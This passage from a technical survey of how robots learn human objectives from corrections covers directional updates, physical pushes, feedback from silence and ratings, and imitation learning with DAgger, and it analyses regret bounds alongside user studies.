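The same idea would solve the robot's problem in the counterexample. If the robot recorded only which way the person turned the arrow, the first correction would show that the best arrow lies in the right half of the circle, and the robot's next choice, the middle of that half, would happen to be the best arrow. If w* pointed elsewhere, each further correction would still halve the range of possible directions, and the regret would be below 0.005 after five corrections. A small correction has little influence on the preference perceptron, but a cut removes just as much whether the correction is large or small.

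The method has the same weaknesses as the cutting-plane method for drivers' routes. One misleading correction can permanently exclude the true weights, so Jin and colleagues let the robot average several corrections before each update. Their guarantee also covers only the volume of the remaining region, and a small volume does not ensure that the guess is close to w*.

Jin and colleagues compared their method with a perceptron-style learner that extrapolated each correction to a whole path. Seventeen volunteers from an engineering college played two computer games, teaching a simulated robot arm to get around an obstacle in one and a simulated quadrotor drone to fly through a gate in the other. They played five rounds of each game with each method. A round counted as a failure if the arm had not succeeded within 20 corrections, or the drone within 15.

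| | Direction only | Perceptron-style learner |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, successful rounds | 98% | 80% |
| Arm, corrections per success | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Drone, successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
| Drone, corrections per success | 3.3 | 12.2 |

The differences in the number of corrections are large and fit the argument about overshooting. But a round succeeded when the robot got past the obstacle, which many different weights would allow, so the results do not show that either method found a path anybody preferred. The controls may also have put the perceptron-style learner at a disadvantage. Players corrected the robot with a keyboard, and for this learner the length of time they held down a key set the size of the correction. A person moving a real arm by hand can see how far it has moved and stop.

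## Pushing a robot while it moves

Someone who pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop usually wants it to stay away for the rest of the movement, not just on the next attempt. Many robots respond to a push with impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring tied it to its planned path. The arm gives way but returns to the path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over.

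In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat a push as evidence that its objective is wrong. Their robot changes the objective's weights while the arm is still moving and replans the path.

### From a push to new weights

Bajcsy and colleagues model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses a sequence of actions while part of the state stays hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's weights w*, and each push is an observation that depends on them. The probability of a push is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the utility that would follow if the robot behaved perfectly after the push. If one push's Q is 1 higher than another's, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it.

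An exact solution would give the best possible response to pushes, but computing it for a real arm would take far too long, so the researchers simplify the problem in four ways.

| What an exact solution would do | What their robot does | What this gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for its own uncertainty | Plans as if it will know the weights at the next step | Acting in order to learn more |
| Keep a probability for every set of weights | Keeps only the most probable set | A measure of how sure it is |
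| Choose the best action in every state | Plans one path and follows it with impedance control | The best action away from that path |
| Judge a push by its long-run value | Spreads the push into an intended path and judges the path | Anything in the push that the path doesn't capture |

The last step uses the same kind of spreading as Zhang and Dragan's method, with a norm based on acceleration. If y_t is the robot's path and ȳ_t the intended one, the probability of ȳ_t under weights w is approximately

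exp(w·Δ_t − λ‖ȳ_t − y_t‖²), where Δ_t = φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t)

and λ expresses how much people dislike effort. The exact formula would also have to consider every other path that the person might have wanted. Bajcsy and colleagues avoid this by approximating around the robot's own path.

They also assume that the true weights are probably near the robot's initial weights w_1, with a bell curve of variance η. The most probable weights after t pushes are then those that maximise

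w·(Δ_1 + … + Δ_t) − ‖w − w_1‖² / (2η)

The effort term has dropped out because it doesn't depend on w. Setting the derivative to zero gives w_{t+1} = w_1 + η(Δ_1 + … + Δ_t), which is the same as

w_{t+1} = w_t + ηΔ_t

This is the preference perceptron's update, with a learning rate η and initial weights that need not be zero. In the derivation, η also reflects how much the designer trusts the initial weights. A designer who trusts them should choose a small η, so that corrections change them slowly.

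### Which guarantee survives

The decision problem has an optimal solution, but after four simplifications nothing limits how far the robot's behaviour is from it. Bajcsy and colleagues do not state a regret bound either. Because the update is the perceptron's, however, the proof for search rankings still applies if its conditions hold. Each planned path must have the highest score under the current weights, and the push, once the robot has spread it along the path, must be α-informative apart from the slack. Repeating the proof with a non-zero start gives

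Reg_T ≤ (1/α) [2R‖w*‖√T + 2‖w*‖‖w_1‖/η + Σ_t ξ_t]

The middle term accounts for starting with the wrong objective. It doesn't grow with T, but it can be large. If R, ‖w*‖ and ‖w_1‖ are all 1 and η is 0.1, the middle term is 20, the same as the first term after 100 rounds.

A round here is one update, so a push that lasts several time steps produces several rounds. The bound covers the regret of the whole path the robot plans at each update. The arm does not finish most of these paths because the next push replaces them, so the bound does not directly limit the cost of the movement the person sees.

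### Ten people correct a wrong objective

To test the method, Bajcsy and colleagues recruited ten people with technical backgrounds. A JACO2 arm carried a cup in three tasks, each starting with a different fault: the arm tilted the cup, held it too high above the table, or carried it over a laptop. Participants attempted each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used only impedance control. They saw the desired path beforehand and had to get the robot to follow it with as little pushing as possible.

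People used less force and spent less time pushing the learning robot, and its path was closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for all three). Their average rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of its predictability did not differ significantly. One participant said that a hard push sometimes seemed to switch the robot into another mode.

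The robot had only two features in each task, speed and the one that needed correcting, so it had little chance to misread a push. The researchers measured cost only on the feature that needed correcting, so they would have missed any damage to the other one. They compared the robot with one that never learns, which shows that learning from pushes helps, but not how close it comes to the best possible result.

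### Pushes about something the robot does not measure

A designer cannot foresee everything that people will care about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) considers a person who pushes a cup down towards the table when the robot has no feature for the cup's height. The robot will still try to explain the push using the features it has.

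Suppose the robot measures only clearance from a laptop, while the person's utility is clearance plus lowness (how close the cup stays to the table). The robot can take three paths.

| Path | Clearance | Lowness | Utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Low | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0 |
| High and wide | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The person always corrects the robot to the low path, which is best, so α = 1. The robot starts with a weight of zero, uses the preference perceptron with a learning rate of 1, and takes the high path in a tie.

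| Task | Weight on clearance | Robot's path | Regret | Clearance gained by the push | Lowness gained by the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | High | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.4 | Over the laptop | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | High | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | −0.2 | Over the laptop | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | High | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average | | | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |

After the fifth task the weight is zero again and the cycle repeats. The robot never settles on the low path, because a path with medium clearance cannot have the highest score when the score depends only on clearance.

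The regret bound can accommodate this. Write the person's utility as w*·φ + m, where m is the value of everything that the features leave out. The proof still limits the total gain in w*·φ to 2R‖w*‖√T, but the person's improvements now also include gains in m. For α-informative corrections, this gives

Reg_T / T ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ_t [m(x_t, ȳ_t) − m(x_t, y_t)]

The gain in the omitted feature replaces the slack in the bound. In the example, this gain averages 0.72, so the bound cannot fall below 0.72, which is exactly the robot's average regret.

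A robot that ignored every push and always took the high path would lose only 0.4 per task, which is less than the learning robot loses even though its corrections are perfect. If the learning robot also measured how low each path is, the same update would lead it to take the low path from the second task on.

The remedy of Bobu and colleagues is to have the robot estimate how well it can explain a push before it learns from it. They add a confidence parameter β to the model of the person and make the probability of a push proportional to

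exp(−β × cost under weights w)

The person pushes at random when β = 0 and almost perfectly when β is very large. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer β together with the weights. They set the length of the weight vector to 1 because doubling the weights and halving β would otherwise leave the model unchanged. If only low values of β are plausible whatever the weights, the robot's features probably do not cover what the person wants. At β = 0, a push is equally likely under all weights, so the robot's beliefs do not change. When β is low but above 0, the robot learns a little from the push. A designer could also have the robot discard a push that implies a low β, or stop and ask.

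The researchers illustrate this with demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through a whole task. Their robot had features for efficiency, the table and the laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of staying close to the table, it assigned most of the probability to the right weights at the highest confidence. After a real person's demonstration of the same behavior, it favored the right weights at a lower confidence. It had no feature for keeping the cup away from the person's body, so after a perfect demonstration of that, it spread the probability almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest confidence. For pushes, which the robot has to interpret immediately, the researchers derived a faster version that estimates the confidence first and then the weights.

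A wrong explanation can still fit a push well. In the example above, a negative weight on clearance fits the first push perfectly, and only the second push contradicts it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect it to get worse as robots get more features, because more features can then fit any single push by accident.

### Pushes that are too strong

Even when the robot has the right features, a person can push too hard. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot arm that alternates between avoiding a pitcher of water and approaching it because the person overcorrects each time.

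An example with one weight shows why. Suppose the weight's true value is 1, the robot's estimate starts at 0, and every push changes the estimate by 0.8 in the right direction. The estimate goes to 0.8, then 1.6, and keeps alternating between these two values. A step of 0.8 reduces the error when the error is 1 or 0.6, but when the estimate is 0.8, the error is only 0.2 and the step increases it to 0.6.

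Mehta and colleagues derive the general condition. If e is the true weights minus the robot's estimate and g is the direction of the update, the error shrinks when

η²‖g‖² < 2η e·g

With one weight, this means that the step must go the right way and be less than twice as long as the error.

Earlier remedies make the robot more cautious. According to Bobu and colleagues, a method by Losey and O'Malley estimates the robot's uncertainty about each weight with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. The robot then plans for the features whose weights have low uncertainty and avoids the others. Another method changes only the weight that best matches a push. If somebody tilts the cup slightly while lowering it, the robot can ignore the tilt, but updating one weight at a time slows its learning.

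StROL adds a second term to the update. A neural network learns this term before the robot is used with real people, by training on simulated people whose pushes contain random errors. The designer supplies a guess about which preferences are likely, and the network is trained to make the update satisfy the condition above for as many simulated pushes as possible. For example, if the designer guesses that people want the robot either to avoid a laptop or to ignore it, many slightly different pushes will lead the robot to learn the same one of these two preferences. The added term cannot be larger than the original update, so it cannot override the person completely.

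The inequality may not hold for real users, because the training is designed to satisfy it only for simulated ones. Even if every push satisfied it, the error might shrink by ever smaller amounts and never reach zero, like the regret in the counterexample to Zhang and Dragan's condition.

In simulations with a robot arm, StROL had lower regret than existing methods when the simulated people resembled those it was trained on. Its regret was still lower when their pushes were much noisier and consistently biased. But when the designer's guess about likely preferences was wrong, StROL did no better than the existing methods.

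Twelve people then taught a seven-jointed Panda arm to carry a cup past a plate and a pitcher. They used the method that changes one weight at a time, the confidence method of Bobu and colleagues, and StROL. Averaged over three tasks, StROL had the lowest regret and needed the least correction time (p < 0.05), and participants found it more intuitive. With the other two methods, some people pushed for a long time without much success, and some gave up after a few corrections.

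This is one of the few studies with people to report regret. Like Zhang and Dragan, the researchers chose the true weights themselves, so they could calculate it. They reported the regret of the path the robot had learned, not the sum over all the rounds of learning. StROL's training had also included the preferences for two of the three tasks, which gave it information the other methods lacked.

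### Pushes that make sense only together

Sometimes a person has to make one thing worse to improve another. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carry a bag of groceries to the wrong end of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time, so pushing the first arm towards the correct end squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape.

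Suppose the person gives a weight of 1 to both progress towards the right end and the shape of the bag. The first push gains 0.5 in progress and loses 0.6 in shape, so the utility falls by 0.1. The second gains 0.5 in progress and 0.6 in shape, so the utility rises by 1.1. Under Shivaswamy and Joachims' later definition of slack, the second push can make up for the first in the regret bound. But a robot that learns from each push separately will infer from the first that the person wants the bag out of shape. If it then replans, it may crush the groceries before the second push.

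Li and colleagues score a whole sequence of K pushes instead. If ȳ_i is the path after push i and a_i is the force of that push, the score under weights w is

D(w) = Σ_i c^(K−i) w·φ(ȳ_i) − γ Σ_i ‖a_i‖²

where c reduces the influence of earlier pushes and γ is the price of effort. The robot compares this score with D_max(w), the highest score that any K pushes could have reached under the same weights. The probability of the sequence is approximately exp(D(w) − D_max(w)). Since nobody can push both arms at once, even the best sequence distorts the bag for a while, so a brief distortion hardly counts against weights that value the bag's shape. Finding D_max takes a long search over both the timing and the force of the pushes. The robot does this search in advance for a set of candidate weights, which leaves only D to compute while the person is pushing.

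Nine people corrected the two arms in person, five times each. The robot had to identify the right weights from three candidates.

| Method | Correct inferences |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence of pushes | 82% |
| Each push separately | 31% |
| Only the final path | 53% |

Learning from each push separately was no better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The estimates sometimes started well and got worse as people added corrections. The final path alone was also a poor guide, because some parts of it kept a good distance from obstacles and others kept the bag in shape, but no part showed that the person wanted both.

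The researchers chose this task because interpreting each push separately is misleading there. In a simpler task, 15 people steered simulated robots in a web browser. With only one robot, the final path was about as informative as the whole sequence of corrections, although a robot that waits for the final path cannot improve the current task. The study measured whether the robot picked the right weights from a short list, not how much utility would be lost if it inferred the wrong ones.

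### What directional corrections guarantee

In the method of Jin and colleagues, each push cuts the region of possible weights, and only the push's direction matters. Let h be the change in the path's features for a small step in that direction. The person wants a lower cost under their own weights w*, so h·w* must be negative. The robot's path already has the lowest cost under its current guess w_t, at least among nearby paths, so a small step doesn't change that cost and h·w_t = 0. (A fixed cost for missing the goal adds the same constant to both expressions.) The cut therefore passes through w_t, and the robot keeps the side that contains w*.

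Every cut removes at least a fixed share of the region, so the number of corrections has a limit that the designer can calculate in advance. Suppose there are d weights, each at most C in size, and the robot stops once the volume of the region is no larger than that of a cube with sides of length 2ε. Jin and colleagues prove that it needs at most

K = d ln(C/ε) / (−ln(1 − 1/d))

corrections. With four weights, C = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 55. With 20 weights it is about 1,525, since K grows roughly with the square of d.

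This is a convergence result, not a regret bound, and neither implies the other. In one simulation by Jin and colleagues, a perceptron-style learner settled on the wrong weights while its regret fell to zero. Their theorem limits the number of corrections but not how poor the robot's movements between them can be.

The theorem bounds only the volume of the final region, so it does not limit the regret. A bound on the distance from the guess to w* would, because a guess at distance ρ has a regret of at most 2Rρ, provided the robot finds the best path for its weights. In the example with four weights, the final region could be 5 units long in one direction if it were less than 0.07 wide in the other three, which would leave one weight almost completely unknown.

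An omitted feature would be more harmful here than for the perceptron. If a robot used the two kinds of push in the clearance example as cuts, the first would rule out every positive weight on clearance and the second would rule out every negative one, leaving no useful weight.

In the computer games described earlier, the 17 volunteers also needed less practice with the directional method than with the perceptron-style learner. With the simulated arm, they failed an average of 0.8 rounds before mastering the perceptron-style learner and none before mastering the directional method. The difference was smaller with the simulated drone and was not statistically significant. Ten of the 17 thought the robot with the directional method was much smarter.

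Jin and colleagues also tried the method on a real quadrotor drone, with one user who had practised on the simulated one. The drone had to fly through a gate and land on a target. It missed the gate on one side on its first flight and flew too low on its second. On the third, it came so close to a pillar that it made an emergency stop. The user had already sent a correction by then, and the fourth flight succeeded. Three corrections were enough, but the theorem does not rule out near collisions like this one.

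In these experiments, the robot restarted its task after each update. Jin and colleagues also describe a version that updates the weights and replans from the robot's current position, as Bajcsy and colleagues' robot does. They state that their theory applies to this version unchanged.

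## A simulated racecar taught by several kinds of feedback

The robots described so far each learned from one or two kinds of correction. But people differ in which kinds they find easy to give. Someone who couldn't steer a car along the right path might still be able to tell it to keep away from the doors. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, propose a single method for many kinds of feedback. The robot converts each piece of feedback into a loss over all its available actions, and any online learning algorithm can then minimise the sum of these losses.

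The method was tested on a simulation of MuSHR, a small autonomous racecar, driving through a house. At every step the car chose one of 64 paths, each a metre long, and a teacher could respond in one of three ways.

| Feedback | What the teacher supplies | Constructed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The path it wants | 0 for that path, 100 for the other 63 |
| Preference | A choice between the car's path and a random one | Feature distance from the preferred path minus distance from the rejected one |
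| Semantic | Whether to go nearer to or further from doors, stairs, chairs and the planned route | For each of these, 0 for paths that comply more than the car's own and 100 for the rest, added up |

The designer has to write these rules, and a rule can get the teacher's preferences wrong. If a teacher cares only about doors, but the teacher's preferred path happens to pass closer to a chair than the car's path does, the semantic rule will also record a preference for chairs.

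### The bound step by step

Let f_t(y) be the constructed loss, shifted so that its minimum is 0, and let ȳ_t be the action that minimizes it. This action serves as the correction, even if the teacher never named it. The proof needs three assumptions.

- **Dominance:** the constructed loss of the robot's choice is at least as large as the utility it would gain by switching to ȳ_t, so f_t(y_t) ≥ U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t).
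- **α-informative feedback:** switching to ȳ_t recovers at least a fraction α of the gap to the best action.
- **Realisability:** some fixed set of weights fits all the feedback almost perfectly.

As a function of the weights, f_t is a step function, like the mug robot's true loss. The researchers therefore replace it with a convex surrogate, the generalised hinge loss:

ℓ_t(w) = max over y of [f_t(y) − w·(φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y))]

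This is zero only if the weights score ȳ_t above every other action by at least that action's constructed loss. (Schmittle and colleagues print the two feature vectors in the opposite order, which would suit a robot that picks the lowest score.)

The bound takes four steps.

1. The α-informative condition gives α Reg_T ≤ Σ_t [U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t)].
2. By dominance, the right side is at most Σ_t f_t(y_t).
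3. The robot's choice scores at least as high as ȳ_t, so the surrogate is never below the constructed loss, and the sum is at most Σ_t ℓ_t(w_t).
4. Online gradient descent keeps this last sum within DL√T of F, the total surrogate loss of the best fixed weights.

Together these give

Reg_T ≤ (F + DL√T) / α

Realisability means that F is zero, or at most of order √T, and the regret is then of order √T/α.

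Dominance is the easiest assumption to satisfy, because the designer can scale up the constructed loss until it is large enough. But doubling the loss doubles the weights needed to fit the same feedback, which doubles D and the bound.

The α-informative condition is harder to meet, especially with preferences. If the teacher prefers the car's own path to the random one, then ȳ_t is the car's own path and the gain is zero, even if a much better path exists. The condition can still hold on average. The random path is the best one about one time in 63, so a teacher who always chooses correctly satisfies the expected condition with α = 1/63. The factor 1/α in the bound is then 63 times as large as for perfect corrections.

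### Feedback that no weights can fit

Schmittle and colleagues justify realisability by assuming that the policy class is expressive enough. A more expressive class can fit more complicated wishes, but not a person's inconsistent answers to the same question.

Suppose the mug robot chooses only between the front corner and the back corner, and every morning the person names the spot they want. Nine times in ten they name the front corner, and one time in ten they are distracted and name the back corner. The constructed loss is 1 for the spot they didn't name. If s is the front corner's score minus the back corner's, the average surrogate loss is

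0.9 max(0, 1 − s) + 0.1 max(0, 1 + s)

This is lowest at s = 1, where it equals 0.2. F is therefore 0.2T, and the bound on the average regret never falls below 0.2/α. Always choosing the worse of these two spots gives an average regret of only 0.2, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though a robot with s = 1 would choose the front corner every morning and have no regret. Setting the constructed loss to 0.2 instead of 1 would still satisfy dominance and lower F to 0.04T, but the designer would have to know the person's utilities to do this safely.

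Helpful corrections can also contradict each other. In the earlier mug example, the person moved the mug from the laptop to the back corner on the first morning, and from the back corner to the front corner on the second. Both moves were improvements. Under the hinge loss, however, each correction counts as the best spot on the desk, and no weights can rank the back corner both above and below the front corner. With a constructed loss of 1, the hinge losses for the two mornings add up to at least 2 under any weights.

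### Coactive learning as a special case

Schmittle and colleagues run into this problem when they apply their method to coactive learning. They set the constructed loss to 1 for every action except the person's, and use the surrogate

ℓ_t(w) = 1 + w·(φ(x_t, y_t) − φ(x_t, ȳ_t))

They acknowledge that this breaks realisability and that the resulting bound, of order (T + √T)/α, is vacuous because it grows linearly with T.

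The preference perceptron's analysis shows that the linear term is unavoidable here. Over T corrections, the surrogate losses of fixed weights w add up to T − w·(Δ_1 + … + Δ_T). The sum of the Δs is the perceptron's final weight vector, whose length is at most 2R√T. Weights of length B therefore cannot bring the total below T − 2RB√T, which is 9,800 for R = B = 1 and 10,000 corrections. Longer weights could lower the total, but weights long enough to bring it to zero would make D grow like √T, so DL√T would be linear in T.

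To recover the √T bound, the researchers observe that the surrogate's gradient gives the perceptron's update, and they return to the proof of Shivaswamy and Joachims. The 1 in the surrogate doesn't affect the gradient, so the worse bound came only from the analysis. The older proof bounds the person's total improvement directly and doesn't need any weights to fit the feedback.

The same solution would work for the other kinds of feedback. The robot can find the action ȳ_t with the lowest constructed loss and pass it to the preference perceptron as an ordinary correction. If the hidden utility is linear in the features, the √T bound then holds under the α-informative condition alone, without dominance or realisability. The robot would lose some information, since the perceptron doesn't use the constructed loss's ranking of the remaining actions.

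### What silence leaves uncorrected

People don't correct everything. In the model of Schmittle and colleagues, a teacher who finds an action good enough does nothing, and the robot applies no loss for that round. Suppose the teacher steps in only when the regret of the robot's choice is above a threshold τ. A silent round then counts as a correction that gains nothing, with ȳ_t = y_t, and its slack is

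ξ_t = α [U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)] ≤ ατ

If the corrections that the teacher does make need no slack, the total slack is at most ατT. Putting this into the preference perceptron's bound gives

Reg_T / T ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + τ

α cancels in the last term, so better corrections do not lower this floor. A robot can stay close to the floor indefinitely. For example, if the person moves the mug only when the loss is above 0.25, a robot that has settled on the back corner will incur a loss of 0.2 every morning and never be corrected.

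A high threshold saves the teacher work. Every correction gains at least ατ, so the teacher makes at most 4R²‖w*‖²/(ατ)² corrections, by the argument Goetschalckx and colleagues used for small improvements. Halving the threshold halves the possible permanent regret but can quadruple the number of corrections.

Silence can mean approval, so a robot that ignores it can miss signs that it is doing well. Once such a robot has found the best spot, it learns only from the person's mistaken corrections, as a search engine does from stray clicks. A designer might prefer to treat silence as approval, but whether silence means approval depends on the person.

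Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied people who taught a virtual agent using rewards and punishments. In 125 of 227 training sessions, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and usually stayed silent after wrong ones. In only 6 did the trainer do the reverse. (In 93 the trainer usually responded to both, and in 3 to neither.) The researchers model a trainer who misjudges an action with probability ε, and who stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seems right and μ₋ after one that seems wrong. The probability of silence is then

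- (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ after a correct action
- εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ after a wrong action

For a trainer who mostly gives rewards, with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the probability of silence is 0.18 after a correct action and 0.82 after a mistake. Loftin and colleagues built algorithms that infer the trainer's strategy during training, and these needed less feedback than algorithms that treat feedback as a numerical reward.

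Silence had the opposite value in a study of the game Pac-Man, *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015). In it, 26 volunteers judged recorded moves and were silent 30% of the time on average. A learner did best when it took silence as approval. But the researchers point out that the recorded moves were much better than random ones, so approving of all of them would also have helped. Telling the teachers that silence would count as approval made the learner do worse. On one of the two boards, its average score was 371, compared with 413 when the instructions were open-ended.

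Someone who can only make corrections cannot give a reward, so their silence is more likely to mean acceptance than it was for Loftin's trainers.

### Three homes and three programmed teachers

In the racecar experiments, Schmittle and colleagues used computer programs as teachers, which let them calculate the hidden loss exactly. One program taught the car to avoid doors, another to avoid stairs and keep right, and the third to avoid chairs and stairs. All three also taught it to follow a planned route. Each program taught in a different simulated home and corrected the car whenever its hidden loss was above 1. The researchers ran ten trials for each combination of teacher and feedback type.

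The learner consistently needed the fewest corrections with action feedback. It needed fewer with preference feedback than with semantic feedback in some homes and more in others, which supports the researchers' case for accepting several kinds of feedback.

With the teacher that avoided doors, the hidden loss fell close to zero within 5,000 steps for all three kinds of feedback. With the other two teachers, it levelled off at around 20. (The results plot's caption mentions only the teacher that avoided chairs and stairs.) Schmittle and colleagues attribute this to the threshold, because the number of corrections had also levelled off, so the teachers were apparently satisfied.

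This explanation doesn't fit the numbers as reported. Schmittle and colleagues define the hidden loss as the difference in cost between the car's path and the best one. A teacher with a threshold of 1 would correct any step that lost more than that, so if the corrections had stopped, no step can have lost more than 1. A plotted value of 20 could fit if it were the sum of at least 20 steps, but they do not describe such a sum. If it refers to single steps, the teachers must have continued to correct the car, and something other than a lack of corrections kept it from improving.

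A separate test does support the idea that thresholds matter. The researchers tested five thresholds, from 0 to 1, for the teacher that avoided chairs and stairs. Lower thresholds led to lower losses and more corrections, as the slack argument predicts. With higher thresholds, the car stopped avoiding the chairs and stairs and just followed its route. The researchers suggest a threshold of about 0.25 to 0.5 as a compromise.

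The researchers also added random noise to the hidden loss the teacher used to work out its feedback, which made the content and timing of its corrections less reliable. More noise led to more corrections and a higher loss. The car still drove well when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, but it ignored the doors completely at 2.

The conditions were also favourable. The teachers' hidden costs were linear in the same features that the car used, so they did not depend on anything the car could not measure, and action feedback came close to satisfying realisability apart from the added noise. The researchers leave trials with people to future work. A later study, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), also generates its corrections by computer. Its algorithm runs several expert models from the same starting point, keeps the best result, and records a correction only if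 that result receives more reward than the original behaviour.

### Praise that depends on earlier behaviour

A fixed rule for turning feedback into a loss assumes that the same response to the same action always means the same thing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption by having Amazon Mechanical Turk workers train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. After every step, the workers gave a response between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats).

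The researchers had programmed the dog in advance. In its first two attempts, it crossed the forbidden area, took a safe detour or took the best route. In its third, it always took the detour. The table shows how people responded to the first step of that third attempt.

| First two attempts | Average response to the same step |
|---|---|
| Crossed the forbidden area | 9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
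| Took the best route | −10.8 |

The same step received praise if it was an improvement and punishment otherwise. The first row differed statistically significantly from each of the others, but the last two rows did not differ significantly from each other.

A rule that treats praise as "this step is right" and punishment as "this step is wrong" would give these responses contradictory losses. If the two were equally common and each carried a loss of 1, no weights could bring the average surrogate loss below 1, even if each person applied a consistent standard.

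MacGlashan and colleagues model the response as an advantage, the value of an action minus the average value of the learner's current behaviour. For example, the robot at the mug desk might put the mug in the back corner, which has a utility of 1.7.

| Robot's usual spot | Utility of the usual spot | Advantage of the back corner |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the laptop | 1.1 | +0.6 |
| Back corner | 1.7 | 0 |
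| Front corner | 1.9 | −0.2 |

The advantage also explains why people give less praise as the learner improves. An action that has become routine is no longer better than usual, so its advantage is close to zero.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), makes an action more or less likely in proportion to the response it gets. If the responses are true advantages on average, it converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER, an earlier algorithm that treats each response as a sample of an action's fixed value, learned only three of the five. In another test, the trainer praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying still. A single later reward was weaker, so TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying still,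 and the robot drove off.

COACH can still settle on poor behaviour when people care less about distant results than immediate ones, because it gives early and late steps the same weight. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, correct this and prove convergence for three kinds of response: an immediate reward, a verdict of right or wrong, and an advantage. The proof assumes that the trainer gives the chosen kind consistently. Like the result for COACH, it does not bound regret during learning.

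Corrections are less vulnerable to this problem than ratings if the learner treats the corrections as comparisons, as the preference perceptron does. A designer could also have the learner interpret ratings relative to a standard behaviour. The bound of Schmittle and colleagues allows this because the constructed loss can differ in every round, but the robot would need to know which behaviour the person was using as the standard. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers can only estimate the learner's policy by watching it.

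People rate the same robot behaviour differently. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people scored a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game in which players look for three cards that fit together under certain rules. Some of the robot's wrong answers included two of the three correct cards, while others came close to satisfying the rules with the wrong cards. In the researchers' statistical models, nine people's scores depended only on the number of correct cards, seven people's only on how close the cards came to satisfying the rules, and 20 people's on both. The robot did not learn during the sessions, so the researchers used each person's model to train a learner in simulation. Although the strategies were all reasonable, some taught the game significantly better than others. People who knew more about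 machine learning were not significantly better teachers.

The threshold for stepping in may not be fixed either. *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (Chi and Malle, 2023) reports that people switch between instructing the robot and evaluating what it did, depending on its recent performance, its overall progress and how much they trust it. Palo Alto University's *How Robot Errors Impact Children's Teaching and Learning* describes a study of 114 children in which those whose robot made no mistakes did less teaching. If a teacher's threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.3 as trust grows, the limit on the permanent average regret rises with it.

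## Taking over from a robot that errs

The regret bounds so far compare each of a robot's choices with the best choice in the same situation, ignoring how the robot got there. A car that has drifted to the edge of the road may steer as well as anyone could from there, and so incur no regret at that moment, although a better driver would have stayed in the middle. When each action affects the situation the robot faces next, a guarantee has to cover the whole run.

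### How small errors compound

The simplest way to teach a car to drive is behaviour cloning. A person drives, and the car learns a policy (a rule that picks an action in every state) that predicts what the person did. The recordings mostly show the middle of the road, because the person drove there. Once the car drifts, it reaches states that the recordings don't cover, so its next action is likely to be worse.

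Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound the damage from a policy's errors. Suppose a run has H steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the person with probability ε in the states the person visits. The policy's expected total cost then exceeds the person's by at most εH². The bound grows with H² because an error can happen at any of the H steps and can raise the cost of up to H steps.

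With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, εH² is 100. That is the largest loss possible in a run, so the bound guarantees nothing. A small error rate can in fact lead to a large loss. A car that has a 1% chance of leaving the road at every step, and hasn't learned to return, spends an average of 37 of its 100 steps off the road. If it always returned after one step, the average would be 1.

More recordings don't help if they are all alike. Ross and colleagues trained a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart on laps driven by a human player. Extra laps did not reduce the number of times the car fell off the track, because almost none of the laps showed how to recover from a mistake.

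### Labels for the states that the robot reaches

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples by letting the robot make its own mistakes.

1. The person drives, and the robot trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The robot drives with its current policy and records the states it reaches.
3. The person labels each of these states with the action they would have taken.
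4. The robot adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and retrains on the whole collection.

Steps 2 to 4 make up one round. After T rounds, the designer keeps the policy that does best in a final test.

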